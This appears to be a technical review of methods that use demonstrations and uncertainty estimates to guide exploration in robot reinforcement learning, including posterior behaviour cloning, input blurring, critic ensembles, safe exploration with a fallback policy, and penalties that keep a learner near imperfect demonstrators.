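*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that first copies recordings that contain no rewards, then improves by reinforcement learning on its own attempts, for which it receives a reward. This second stage, called *RL fine-tuning*, usually relies on the copied policy to choose what to try, so the learner cannot be rewarded for an action that the policy never takes.

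They define *demonstrator action coverage* with a number γ. A policy π has coverage γ if, for every state s and action a at every step,

π(a | s) ≥ γ · π_demonstrator(a | s).

With γ = 0.1, the learner may need ten times as many samples as the demonstrator to see a given action. Coverage does not guarantee that fine-tuning will succeed, but in some environments a learner without coverage cannot even match the demonstrator. The definition also does not account for actions that the demonstrator never takes, however good they are.

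Their proof that copying can destroy coverage uses a single choice among three buttons. Suppose the demonstrator presses A 98% of the time, and B and C 1% each. In one version of the problem, only B gives a reward, worth 1 point. In the other, only C does. Ten recordings contain only A with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. In that case, a policy that copies the recorded frequencies never presses B or C. It gathers the same data in both versions however long it practises, so nobody could tell from that data which button gives the reward. The best available strategy is to guess between B and C, which on average scores half a point less than pressing the right button.

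The demonstrator in this example earns only 0.01 per attempt because it rarely presses the button that gives the reward. A learner that still tried that button occasionally could discover its value and earn 1, but copying the demonstrator removes that chance. A neural network seldom gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but a probability of one in a million has nearly the same effect.

Acting at random now and then lets the learner try actions missing from the demonstrations, but the resulting mistakes add up in long tasks. In the diver's grid with 50 rows, a policy that copies a dive to the chest perfectly except for pressing at random 10% of the time makes a mistake on 5% of its steps and succeeds in only 7.7% of attempts. Pressing at random 1% of the time raises success to 78%, but the learner then tries the missing actions a tenth as often.

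Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this trade-off can be severe. In some environments, a policy that spreads noise evenly can match the guarantee for cloning only if its coverage is at most on the order of H²S·log N/(A·N), where H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of actions and N the number of recordings. More recordings raise the standard for performance and reduce the noise allowed, even in rare states where the learner still needs it.

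### Allowing for what the recordings missed

*Posterior behaviour cloning* adds variety only where the recordings leave the demonstrator's behaviour in doubt. It begins with a prior that treats all possible demonstrators as equally likely, updates it with the recordings by Bayes' rule, and averages the behaviour of the demonstrators that remain plausible. If a state appears n times in the recordings, and the demonstrator took action a in n_a of them, the resulting policy is

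π(a | s) = (n_a + 1) / (n + A).

In a state with no recordings, all actions are equally likely.

The formula is easy to derive for two actions, left and right. Let p be the probability that the demonstrator goes right. Before any recordings, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n recordings of "left", each value has a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the weighted average of p is 1/(n + 2).

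| Recordings, all "left" | Probability of "right", exact copy | Probability of "right", posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 in 5 |
| 30 | 0 | 1 in 32 |
| 300 | 0 | 1 in 302 |

Varying the policy's actions does little harm in a state with three recordings, because the demonstrator rarely goes there and copying the recordings exactly may be wrong anyway. The policy hardly varies its actions in a state with 300 recordings, so it can still complete long sequences that the demonstrator performed reliably.

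The formal guarantee applies to a mixture of the exact copy and a slightly smoothed version of the posterior policy, in which the smoothed policy has weight 1/max(A, H, log(HN)). The mixture falls short of the demonstrator by an amount of the same order as cloning does, and its coverage of the demonstrator's rarer actions is about 1/(A + H), ignoring logarithms. Wagenmaker and colleagues also prove that no policy with the same performance guarantee can have coverage much above 1/A, so the mixture is close to the best possible when episodes are short compared with the number of actions.

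This mixture is much more cautious than the table suggests. With two actions and 50-step episodes, the posterior part has a weight of only 1/50, so after three recordings of "left", the mixture gives "right" a probability below 1% instead of 20%.

The last row of the table matters most when the learner is meant to outperform its demonstrator. After 300 recordings of "left", the policy almost never goes right, whether the right leads to a wet floor or to a shortcut. Posterior behaviour cloning keeps the learner from discarding actions the demonstrator would sometimes take, but it does not direct the learner to actions the demonstrator consistently overlooked.

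### From counting to robot arms

A robot arm rarely returns to exactly the same state, and its actions vary continuously, so counting how often each action was taken in each state doesn't help. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore begin with a simpler case, in which the demonstrator's actions follow a bell curve with known variance σ² around an unknown average. If the prior on that average has a variance of 1, uncertainty about the average after n recordings adds σ²/(σ² + n) to the policy's variance. With σ² = 1, this adds 0.25 after three recordings and about 0.003 after 300.

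For real tasks, they approximate this in three steps:

1. They create several versions of the dataset by drawing from the recordings at random with replacement, and train a network on each version to predict the demonstrator's action.
2. For each recorded state, they measure how much the networks' predictions differ.
3. They add random noise of that size to the recorded action, and train the final policy on the noisy actions.

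The final policy is a *diffusion policy*, which turns random numbers into an action through a series of small corrections. It can represent several ways of acting in the same state. The whole procedure uses ordinary supervised learning, so designers can add it to existing cloning systems with few changes.

Approximating the posterior by resampling loses part of what makes the theory work, because resampling cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded. In the example with three recordings of "left", every resampled dataset also contains only "left", so resampling alone would produce no disagreement and no chance of going right. Resampling can, though, pick up the small differences between people and attempts in robot recordings. Wagenmaker and colleagues have a procedure that recovers the exact posterior in the bell-curve case by adding noise to the actions before training each network, but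 they found that resampling usually worked better in practice.

A second difference is that the theory prescribes completely random actions in unfamiliar states, while the practical method adds noise only to recorded states. In unrecorded states, the variety of the policy's actions depends on how the network happens to generalise.

### Gains after fine-tuning

The experiments used 16 kitchen tasks from Libero-90 and three tasks from Robomimic, another simulated collection. The recordings were deliberately limited so that the policies had room to improve. In one set of tests, each policy first made 2,000 attempts at a task, and a network learned from the successes and failures to estimate the value of an action. In later attempts, the policy proposed several actions at each step, and the robot took the one with the highest estimated value. The table gives success rates in percent.

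| Task | Cloning | Cloning with equal noise everywhere | Posterior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 68.1 | 76.1 | 81.3 |
| Move a can | 76.9 | 82.4 | 84.5 |
| Fit a square nut | 54.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |
| 16 Libero kitchen tasks | 36.3 | 47.6 | 63.4 |

On the Libero tasks, the three policies started at 22.2%, 20.9% and 23.5%, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why posterior cloning improved much more. The gains on the other tasks were smaller. After 1,000 attempts instead of 2,000, equal noise did slightly better than posterior cloning on the can task (77.9% to 75.0%).

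Posterior cloning also helped two other fine-tuning methods: DSRL, which leaves the diffusion policy unchanged and learns which random numbers to start it with, and DPPO, which adjusts the policy's weights. In several of these tests, policies trained by posterior cloning reached 75% success with about half as many samples as those trained by ordinary cloning. The advantage depended on scarce data, and on the square-nut task ordinary cloning caught up once there were 50 recordings.

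On a real WidowX arm, Wagenmaker and colleagues collected ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot, then gave each policy 100 practice attempts. Cloning improved from 3 to 5 successes in 20 trials, and posterior cloning from 7 to 13. When the researchers replaced the corn with a banana that the robot only had to pick up, cloning improved from 2 to 10 and posterior cloning from 4 to 16. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because each result comes from only 20 trials and the researchers chose the best settings separately for each method.

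A further experiment tested whether posterior cloning explores better or only offers a wider choice of actions later. On the cube-lifting task, one policy made the 2,000 practice attempts and another proposed actions afterwards.

| Policy that practised | Policy that proposed actions afterwards | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Cloning | 68.1% |
| Cloning | Posterior cloning | 82.7% |
| Posterior cloning | Cloning | 29.4% |
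| Posterior cloning | Posterior cloning | 81.3% |

Practising with the posterior policy brought no benefit. The entire gain came from having more varied actions to choose from once the value estimates existed. This result is from only one task, and the two roles cannot be separated in the same way for DSRL or DPPO. But it is the most direct evidence on whether uncertainty about the demonstrator improves exploration, and it suggests that the main benefit comes from the wider choice of actions instead.

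### Blurring the input instead of the action

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TMRL*, object to adding noise to actions. Noise drawn separately at each step tends to make a robot jitter, because a push to the left may be followed by a push to the right. To discover that it should pick up a different cup, a robot needs to make one coherent reach towards it.

They add noise to the policy's input instead. During training, the policy receives a blurred description of the situation and a number giving the amount of blur, and learns to predict the recorded actions. With no blur, it behaves like an ordinary clone. With a little blur, it cannot distinguish similar situations, so it also produces motions recorded in situations like the current one. With maximum blur, the description contains no information about the situation, and the policy draws from the full mixture of recorded motions.

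Hong and colleagues prove a bound on how different the blurred policy's behaviour can be in two situations c and c′:

difference ≤ E‖w‖ · ‖c − c′‖ / σ.

Here the difference is the largest gap between the probabilities the policy gives to any set of actions in the two situations, σ is the amount of blur, and E‖w‖ is the average length of a standard random noise vector. When the situation is a single number, E‖w‖ is about 0.8, so a blur of σ = 4 limits the difference to 0.2 for two situations one unit apart. The proof shows that blur makes behaviour overlap, but this helps only if someone recorded a useful motion in a nearby situation.

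During fine-tuning, a second policy learns from the reward to choose the amount of blur at every decision, along with the random numbers that start the diffusion process. In one real-world task, the robot had to put a toy sausage in a pot, but under the pretrained policy it almost always reached for a carrot. After fine-tuning, the system used more blur at the start, which allowed the robot to reach for the sausage, and less once the robot had picked it up, because the pretrained policy could already place an object in the pot.

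TMRL therefore does not estimate uncertainty in advance. Pretraining provides an adjustable range of behaviour, and reward determines where in that range the learner operates. Without a reward, a designer would have to fix the amount of blur or find another signal to control it.

### A test beyond the recordings

Hong and colleagues compared the blurred policy with posterior cloning on goals that the recordings did not cover. In a cube-moving task, they removed all training data in which the cube or its target lay beyond a certain line, then placed the targets beyond it. Before any fine-tuning, they counted how often at least one of several attempts succeeded. Cloning and posterior cloning both scored zero, however many attempts they had. The blurred policy sometimes succeeded, and it also did better than both in a maze larger than the one in the recordings.

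After fine-tuning, TMRL succeeded in nearly all attempts on both tasks. DSRL reached about 90% in the maze but stayed near zero on the cube, and starting it from a posterior-cloned policy made little difference. The next-best method on the cube task succeeded about a third as often as TMRL. These results are averages over five runs.

The zero scores show that posterior cloning can fail completely when a task lies outside the recorded region, but they do not establish that jitter was the reason. The practical version of posterior cloning adds noise only at recorded states, so it might have failed beyond the line even with smooth, coherent noise. The experiments do not include a version with that kind of noise.

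Hong and colleagues also used real robots, controlled by π0, a general-purpose policy that converts camera images and written instructions into a list of numbers and acts on them. They blurred these numbers. The tasks were putting a sausage in a pot, putting a toy shrimp in a drawer, and pressing a button. TMRL reached nearly perfect success on all three within about an hour of practice, while DSRL learned none of them. The researchers did not test posterior cloning, because it had performed much like DSRL in simulation and would have required retraining the large policy. The claim that blurring works better than action noise on physical robots is therefore untested.

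On the robots, broad exploration with strong blur sometimes produced unsafe motions, so the researchers limited the blur to 60% of its maximum on one robot and 10% on the other. They say TMRL needs a safety filter or a model of the environment before anyone can use it reliably.

### Disagreement about value

Posterior cloning varies its actions wherever it cannot predict the demonstrator, even if the choice hardly affects the outcome. Luo, Sun and Song (2026), in *DF-ExpEnse*, measure uncertainty about the outcome itself. They use ten *critics*, networks that each estimate how much reward will follow an action. At every step, a diffusion policy proposes three actions, and the robot takes the one with the highest score:

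score = lowest estimate + 0.5 × standard deviation of the estimates.

For example, suppose three critics all value action A at 0.50, but value action B at 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85. A scores 0.50. B's lowest estimate is 0.45 and its standard deviation is about 0.16, so B scores 0.53 and the robot tries it. A robot that considered only the lowest estimates would choose A and might never learn that B was better.

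One of the three proposals always comes from the original pretrained policy. During fine-tuning, the current policy may settle on a single way of acting, leaving the critics no real alternatives to compare. Removing the original policy's proposal slowed learning in every test of this component. A rule that always took the highest-valued action had done worse than ordinary DSRL on the manipulation tasks, but adding the original policy's proposal greatly improved it.

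When several robots practise at once, each one rescales its value estimates and its disagreement by their spread across the group. Luo and colleagues describe this as collaboration, and it did speed up learning. But the rescaling affects a robot's choice only by changing how much disagreement counts relative to value. Two robots in the same situation can still choose the same action, so the gain may come partly from a better-adjusted weight.

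Averaged over three runs, DF-ExpEnse generally learned faster than its rivals on simulated manipulation and walking tasks, except for lifting a cube, which was easy for all the methods. A rule based on uncertainty about the environment did worse. It ignored value and chose the action whose next state a group of prediction models disagreed about most. This suggests that value is a better guide when there is a reward, but the rule both used a different type of uncertainty and ignored value, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these two differences.

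DF-ExpEnse requires pretraining only for the policy that proposes actions. The critics can start with random weights and learn from rewards during practice. Without a reward, they would all learn that every action is worth zero, and any remaining disagreement among them would indicate only that an action was unfamiliar. The pretrained policy still helps early on because it limits the critics' choice to actions that resemble a person's.

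### Uncertainty as a reason to fall back

If the robot carrying the cup predicts that the floor on the right may be wet, its uncertainty is a reason both to investigate and to be careful. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) builds both responses into a method called SOOPER. The designer supplies a cautious policy that is safe but not very good, which may come from a simulator or recorded data. The robot also learns several models that predict how the environment responds, and uses their disagreement to measure its uncertainty.

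The environment assigns a cost to dangerous events, such as hitting an obstacle, and the designer sets a limit on the expected total. Before each action, the robot adds up

cost so far + predicted cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy + a penalty for uncertainty.

If the sum is below the limit, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over. With a limit of 10, a cost so far of 4 and a predicted further cost of 3, the robot may proceed if the uncertainty penalty is 2, but must fall back if it is 4. (The full method also gives less weight to later costs.)

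The robot plans new behaviour inside its learned model, where mistakes do no harm. It receives a bonus for uncertainty, so it favours plans that lead to places where it can learn something. A simulated attempt ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the robot receives a low estimate of what that policy would earn from there. This encourages it to find plans that are safer to follow and that outperform the cautious policy. As the models improve, the penalty shrinks and the robot can go to places it previously had to avoid.

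Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, while the average reward lost compared with the best safe policy approaches zero. A limit on expected cost is not a promise that no single attempt will end in a collision. The proof also requires the starting policy to be safe under every environment that the initial model considers plausible, and the model to be *well calibrated*. For the true next state f and the predicted next state μ, this means

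|f − μ| ≤ β · σ

for every state and action, where σ is the estimated uncertainty and β is a suitable constant. If σ is too small somewhere, the robot may enter that area without falling back.

In five sets of simulated tests, the cautious policy came from an environment whose dynamics differed from those of the one where the robot learned. SOOPER stayed within the safety limit throughout training in all five, and did at least as well as any other method that also did so. In five repeated experiments with a real remote-controlled race car, which had to drive around three tyres to a target, SOOPER stayed within the limit and earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy.

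A Bayesian imitator, which weighs several hypotheses about the demonstrator, can also constrain a learner. The learner's caution then depends on what the demonstrator might do rather than what the environment might do.

### Choosing which demonstrations to collect

Uncertainty about the demonstrator is more naturally used to decide what to ask the demonstrator to show next than to guide exploration. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (CoMP; Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to select demonstrations for fine-tuning an existing robot policy. The method applies to *flow-matching* policies, which resemble diffusion policies and turn random numbers into an action in a series of small steps. CoMP estimates how much the finished action would change if the network's last layer had other weights that fit the training data about equally well.

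In an earlier method, BayesDiff, the estimate of this uncertainty shrinks to zero as the steps become smaller. Suppose uncertain weights shift an action by a random amount with variance 1 over the whole process. If the process has 100 steps, each contributes a hundredth of the shift. BayesDiff in effect draws new weights at every step, so the contributions partly cancel and their total variance is 100 × (1/100)², or 0.01. But a real network uses the same weights at every step, so the contributions all point the same way and the total variance remains 1. CoMP accounts for this by tracking the connection between the weights and the partly built action.

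In the selection test, a policy had learned some household tasks and had to learn others. The researchers chose between 25 and 250 further demonstrations from a pool, either at random or using uncertainty scores for each demonstration's opening moment. Averaged over these budgets and five separately trained policies, the better of two versions of CoMP raised success by 3.5 percentage points more than random selection did. The other version, which uses a simpler approximation, helped little.

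Several older methods came close to this result once Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues gave them the same extra information about the robot's observations, so only part of the gain comes from how CoMP treats the steps. The robot did not explore in this experiment, and people had already recorded all the demonstrations in the pool. But the measure suits its purpose here, because a new demonstration directly reduces uncertainty about what a demonstrator would do.

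### Estimates under unfamiliar conditions

Exploration takes an agent away from its training data, and its uncertainty estimates are hardest to trust there. A group of networks trained on similar recordings can agree on a wrong answer. If the cup was to the left of the kettle in every recording, the networks may all learn to reach left of the kettle, and may still agree when the cup is on the right.

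Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues tested this problem most directly. In ten simulated tabletop tasks, they kept the images the same and made the instructions less specific. Success fell as the instructions became vaguer, so a useful uncertainty estimate should have risen. But with the standard version of the network's last layer, the estimates from CoMP and five other methods hardly changed. That layer receives only the information it needs to produce a motion, so the network may already have discarded the signs that an instruction was ambiguous.

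The researchers then gave the uncertainty calculation direct access to the network's internal summary of the images, the instruction and the robot's position, without changing the robot's actions. All but one of the estimates now rose as the instructions became vaguer. In a separate test, CoMP had matched the spread of a large set of sampled networks to within 0.2%, yet in the instruction test it barely responded to vague wording until it received the extra input. Closely matching a model of uncertainty is therefore not enough to show that a method works, because the model may leave out an important source of uncertainty.

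They also tested whether uncertainty could predict failure when objects and arms started in altered positions, and on nine simulated tasks that the policy had not trained on. On the new tasks, the better version of CoMP correctly classified 79.4% of attempts as successes or failures. The researchers had chosen tasks with success rates between 30% and 70%, so always predicting the more common outcome would be right for roughly 50% to 70% of attempts. But they set the alarm threshold for each task using 20 earlier attempts at it, which a robot facing a new task would not have. The calculation also took 1.85 seconds per decision, too slow for many robots to use while moving.

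The other studies offer less direct evidence. Except when they replaced the corn with a banana, Wagenmaker and colleagues fine-tuned their policies on tasks that the recordings covered. They did not check whether their networks disagreed most where the networks' predictions of the demonstrator were least accurate. The cube experiment by Hong and colleagues shows that the resulting variety can be useless outside the recordings, but it does not measure the uncertainty estimates. Luo and colleagues trained their critics in the same environment in which they used them, so they did not test calibration in a new environment.

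SOOPER faced changed dynamics, and its safety record suggests that its uncertainty estimates were large enough where safety depended on them. It could also correct its models after every episode with data from the new environment, and it had a safe policy to use in the meantime. A policy that learns its uncertainty estimate from recordings and keeps it fixed in a new kitchen has neither advantage.

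## Experiments on holding a learner close to its demonstrations

A robot that starts by copying people who walk left around a table may keep going left long after it could have found that going right is shorter. Designers often keep a learner close to its demonstrations on purpose, because a learner that gets few rewards can wander far from anything useful.

### Four ways to anchor a learner

The simplest way to keep a learner close to its demonstrations is to train a policy to imitate them, then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning. Developers of language models do this when they train on example answers first. The imitation policy determines what the learner tries at first, but nothing pulls the learner back toward the demonstrations afterwards.

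A designer can also put demonstrations in the learner's memory. Many algorithms store past steps in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it. RLPD, a widely used method, mixes demonstrated steps, with their rewards, into those samples. The learner learns from these steps where the demonstrated actions lead, but it isn't directly trained to copy them. Dong, Lessing and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Imitation Guidance* that this uses the demonstrations only indirectly.

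An *imitation loss* pulls harder. It continues behaviour cloning during reinforcement learning, so the learner has to balance earning reward against predicting the demonstrator's actions. Finally, a *distance penalty* subtracts an amount from the reward that grows as the learner's policy π departs from the demonstrator's policy π_E. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

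KL(π‖π_E) = Σ π(a) · log[π(a) / π_E(a)],

which averages over the learner's own actions how much more probable the learner makes them than the demonstrator does.

### What a penalty does to the best policy

For a single decision with rewards r(a), the learner maximises

Σ π(a) r(a) − β · KL(π‖π_E),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another brings no gain. The derivative r(a) − β log[π(a)/π_E(a)] − β must therefore be the same for every action the demonstrator sometimes takes. Rearranging gives

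π(a) = π_E(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose people go right 1% of the time, and going right is worth 1 more than going left. The odds of going right start at 1 to 99, and the formula multiplies them by exp(1/β). With β = 1, the multiplier is about 2.7, and the learner goes right about 2.7% of the time. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, and it goes right 99.6% of the time. But if the copy gave "right" a probability of zero, the learner would never go right, whatever the β and however large the reward, so action coverage matters for a penalised learner too.

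Long tasks need a much weaker penalty. In a deterministic environment, the formula also applies to whole sequences of actions. If a shortcut takes ten moves, and the demonstrator makes each of them 1% of the time, the demonstrator takes the whole shortcut with probability 10⁻²⁰. If the shortcut is worth 1 more than the usual route, the learner prefers it only when β is below about 0.022.

An imitation loss behaves differently, because it averages over the demonstrator's actions instead of the learner's. The same calculation, with weight λ on the loss, gives these probabilities of going right:

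| Form of anchoring | Demonstrator goes right 1% of the time | Demonstrator never goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, β = 1 | 2.7% | 0% |
| Penalty, β = 0.1 | 99.6% | 0% |
| Imitation loss, λ = 1 | 10% | 0% |
| Imitation loss, λ = 0.1 | 90% | 90% |

A weak imitation loss lets the learner adopt an action that nobody demonstrated, but it also keeps the learner going left a tenth of the time, because dropping a demonstrated action altogether would make the loss infinite. These figures assume perfect optimisation. If the learner starts from a clone that has no chance of going right, it never discovers the value of going right, whichever form of anchoring it has.

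### Optimal in theory, the mentor's route in practice

An early account of this problem comes from Price and Boutilier (2011), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, a paper that first appeared in 2003. In *implicit imitation*, the learner watches a mentor move from state to state but does not see the mentor's actions. The learner knows its own reward, which may differ from the mentor's, and has to find out what its actions do. It estimates the value of a state as

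V(s) = R(s) + γ · max(value after its own best action, value after the mentor's move),

where R(s) is the learner's reward in that state and γ discounts the future.

The learner could make the mentor's move too, so the extra term would change nothing if the learner already knew its environment. The term helps a great deal early in learning, when the learner may have watched the mentor cross a state many times but hardly tried its own actions there. It carries the value of a distant goal back along the mentor's path. In a maze with a 133-step solution, a learner with a mentor had reliable value estimates after about 20,000 steps, compared with about 200,000 for one without.

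In theory, a poor mentor does no lasting harm if the learner keeps trying every action often enough, because the learner's own estimates become accurate and it converges to the same optimum as it would without a mentor. In practice, designers reduce exploration sooner than the theory allows, in order to benefit from the mentor early. The mentor's route can then look better than alternatives that neither the mentor nor the learner has tried, and Price and Boutilier warn that the learner may settle for it.

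They tested this with four mazes made of loops, where each loop had an upper and a lower path. Penalties made the upper paths best for the mentor and the lower ones best for the learner. Their measure of disagreement, *fracture*, is the average distance from a state where the mentor and learner should act differently to the nearest state where they should act alike. Longer loops have higher fracture. The table shows how many of ten runs found the learner's best route. Dashes mark combinations without a reported result.

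| Setting | Fracture 0.5 | Fracture 1.7 | Fracture 3.5 | Fracture 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 9 | 0 | – | – |
| 0.001 | – | 8 | – | – |
| 0.0005 | – | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | – | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.00005 | – | – | – | 10 |

The setting that Price and Boutilier label the "initial exploration rate" more likely measures how quickly exploration fades. Success rises as the setting falls, yet they conclude that higher fracture calls for more exploration. If so, a schedule that worked nine times out of ten with short loops failed every time with somewhat longer ones.

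The researchers had adjusted the penalties so that an ordinary learner would find the best route about equally fast in all four mazes, so the mentor's example is the most likely cause of the difference. But the table does not include a learner without a mentor, so it cannot show how often learners did worse with a mentor than they would have alone. Price and Boutilier doubt that this happens often. They argue that if a task is hard enough to need a mentor, a learner on its own would probably not have found the better route either, and that a mediocre solution is often better than none.

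A mentor whose abilities differ from the learner's can do more obvious damage. In one test, the mentor could move east and the learner could not. The learner kept returning to states whose high value depended on that move, and a learner without a mentor eventually overtook it. Price and Boutilier then had the learner compare the mentor's moves with the effects of its own actions, and ignore the mentor wherever none of its actions matched. This could make the learner give up on the mentor too soon. When a river that carried a penalty blocked the way to the goal, the learner succeeded only after they had it search for a short detour around each impossible move before dismissing the mentor's advice.

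Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, bring the idea to neural networks. Their agent infers the mentor's missing actions from its own experience of what actions do. When a confidence measure indicates that the agent can do better than the mentor, its training shifts from the mentor's examples to its own experience. It earned up to 130% more reward per episode than DQN, a standard algorithm that learns without a mentor. Another version, for agents and mentors with different actions, learned up to 64% faster than the methods it was compared with. The comparison with DQN measures how much having a mentor helps, but doesn't show how completely the agent escapes a bad one.

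### Penalties with a flawed demonstrator

Jing, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance*, explain why a learner with a fixed penalty for departing from flawed demonstrations does not reach the best policy, even with more practice. At the policy that earns the most reward, a small change in behaviour has almost no effect on the reward, but a small change towards the flawed demonstrator can still reduce the penalty. The learner can therefore improve its combined score, the reward minus the penalty, by moving away from the best policy.

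For example, suppose the best speed for carrying a cup is 1 unit faster than the demonstrator's. The learner minimizes its squared distance from the best speed plus λ times its squared distance from the demonstrator's speed, so it settles 1/(1 + λ) units above the demonstrator's speed. With λ = 1 it stays halfway between the two speeds, and with λ = 0.1 it gets 91% of the way to the best speed.

Their alternative limits the learner's distance from the demonstrator instead of penalizing it. Within a distance d, only the reward affects the learner. If it starts farther away, it first moves closer. In the cup example, a limit of 0.5 holds the learner at the halfway point, but any limit of 1 or more lets it reach the best speed. Since nobody knows in advance how large d should be, d grows by a fixed percentage after each update. At 1% per update, it doubles in about 70 updates.

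Jing and colleagues report consistent improvements over earlier methods on simulated control tasks with imperfect demonstrations. However, the designer still has to choose how fast the limit grows, and the right rate depends on how bad the demonstrator is. A limit that grows too slowly acts like a permanent restriction, while with one that grows too fast, the learner loses guidance before it has found any reward.

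In *Hybrid Policy Optimization from Imperfect Demonstrations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues propose that the demonstrator's stand-in can also improve along with the learner. They train a guide policy that at first clones the demonstrator. They also train a second network to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the learner's, and its outputs shift the guide's training towards the learner's own behaviour as training goes on. The learner receives a penalty for its distance from the guide, and this penalty shrinks over time. The method beat several others on walking robots with sparse rewards, simulated football and drone flight, and they found that the number and quality of demonstrations had little effect on its performance.

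### Deciding when to imitate

A learner that receives rewards can also judge each demonstrated action separately. An earlier method called the *Q-filter* estimates how much reward will follow the demonstrator's action and the learner's own, and applies the imitation loss only where the demonstrator's action has the higher estimate.

The Q-filter can hurt learning when most demonstrations are bad. In *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm to pick up and place objects using one expert recording and 99 recordings of random movement. The learner with the Q-filter did worse than one with no demonstrations. Value estimates are unreliable early in training, so the filter probably let through many random movements that only looked better than the learner's own.

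Zhu and colleagues' method, SPReD, takes that unreliability into account. It trains ten networks to estimate values and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. One version sets the weight on imitation to the probability that the demonstrator's action is better:

weight = Φ(A / √(σ_d² + σ²)).

Here A is the difference between the average estimates for the two actions, σ_d and σ are the standard deviations of those estimates across the ten networks, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the demonstrator's action looks better by 0.1, the weight is 0.53 when both standard deviations are 1, 0.76 when they are 0.1, and practically 1 when they are 0.01. The Q-filter would give full weight in all three cases.

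The other version, SPReD-E, sets the weight to exp(A/β) − 1 and keeps it between 0 and 1. Here β measures how widely the value estimates spread, and is not a penalty. The two versions differ most when the learner has learned almost nothing. The first version then gives imitation half its full weight, while SPReD-E gives it almost none.

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five runs, after one million practice steps (ten million for stacking). All the learners also learned from failed attempts by treating whatever they had reached as the goal. The ensemble Q-filter averages ten value estimates but still makes an all-or-nothing choice.

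| Task | No demonstrations | Q-filter | Ensemble Q-filter | RLPD | SPReD-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 30.4 | 79.2 | 88.0 | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| Slide an object | 4.0 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 16.0 | 24.0 |
| Pick up and place | 8.0 | 60.8 | 68.8 | 64.0 | 88.8 |
| Stack two blocks | 0.8 | 4.8 | 14.4 | 6.4 | 92.0 |
| Stack three blocks | 0.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 38.4 |
| Turn a block in the hand | 7.2 | 76.0 | 85.6 | 1.6 | 83.2 |
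| Turn an egg in the hand | 0.0 | 5.6 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 16.0 |
| Turn a pen in the hand | 0.0 | 20.8 | 26.4 | 0.0 | 28.8 |

Zhu and colleagues report a success rate up to 14 times higher than existing methods. This figure compares SPReD-E with RLPD on stacking two blocks. The improvement over the ensemble Q-filter is about sixfold on that task and more than ninefold on stacking three blocks, where SPReD-E still failed more often than it succeeded.

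Simpler methods did about as well as SPReD-E on three tasks. RLPD nearly matched it at pushing, and the ensemble Q-filter was slightly better at turning a block and slightly worse at turning a pen. The ordinary Q-filter was adequate when the demonstrations came from an expert, because most of the expert's actions were worth copying. With five demonstrations, the ensemble Q-filter performed reasonably well, but its results varied more from run to run.

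In the test with 99 random recordings, both versions of SPReD kept learning well. Zhu and colleagues prove that the weight on an inferior demonstrated action falls to zero if the learner's value estimates become correct, which requires enough exploration. SPReD compares the demonstrator's action only with the learner's currently preferred action, so it does not direct the learner to a third action better than both. Zhu and colleagues also saw demonstrations slow later learning in some tasks that require great dexterity.

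### Using demonstrations only to choose what to try

Dong and colleagues remove the imitation loss altogether. Their method, Data-Guided Noise, lets demonstrations influence which actions the learner tries but not which actions it is trained to prefer. During practice it draws each action from a bell curve,

a ~ N(μ(s), Σ(s)).

Reinforcement learning sets the centre μ(s). A separate network learns the spread Σ(s) by making the demonstrated actions as probable as possible around the current centre.

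Suppose in some state the learner keeps the arm still, while the demonstrators move it 2 centimetres to the right. The best-fitting spread in the left-right direction is 2 centimetres, so the learner tries fairly large movements both left and right. In directions where it already matches the demonstrators, it adds little noise. When a movement to the right earns a reward, ordinary reinforcement learning moves the centre of the spread.

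The noise grows with the gap between the learner and the demonstrators, so it also grows when the learner finds a better way of acting than theirs. Dong and colleagues therefore either reduce the noise exponentially over time or switch it off once half of the last ten attempts have succeeded.

Data-Guided Noise matched or beat RLPD on all seven simulated tasks tested, three with a robot hand and four with an arm, all with sparse rewards. The gains were largest on the hardest tasks, such as moving a ball to a target with the hand, where performance doubled. The best gains over earlier methods were two- to threefold. An imitation loss did worse, and on a door-opening task it made the learner alternate between improving and scoring zero. Each average comes from only three runs.

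The spread of the noise has to depend on the state. When the spread was the same everywhere, the method fell behind RLPD on two of the arm tasks. Letting the network also learn to shift the centre of the noise towards the demonstrations made little difference to the results, so the benefit does not depend on keeping the noise centred on the learner's own action.

Dong and colleagues compared their method with imitation-bootstrapped reinforcement learning, a more direct form of imitation in which a cloned policy and the learner each propose an action and the robot takes the one with the higher estimated value. The two methods performed about equally on two arm tasks when the clone was fully trained. Imitation-bootstrapped reinforcement learning did much worse when its clone had trained for only 100 steps, or when the recordings came from inexperienced operators who did the task in different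 ways. All of those operators' recordings ended in success, so the test shows that Dong and colleagues' method tolerates varied and clumsy demonstrations, but not that it tolerates demonstrations that lead somewhere useless.

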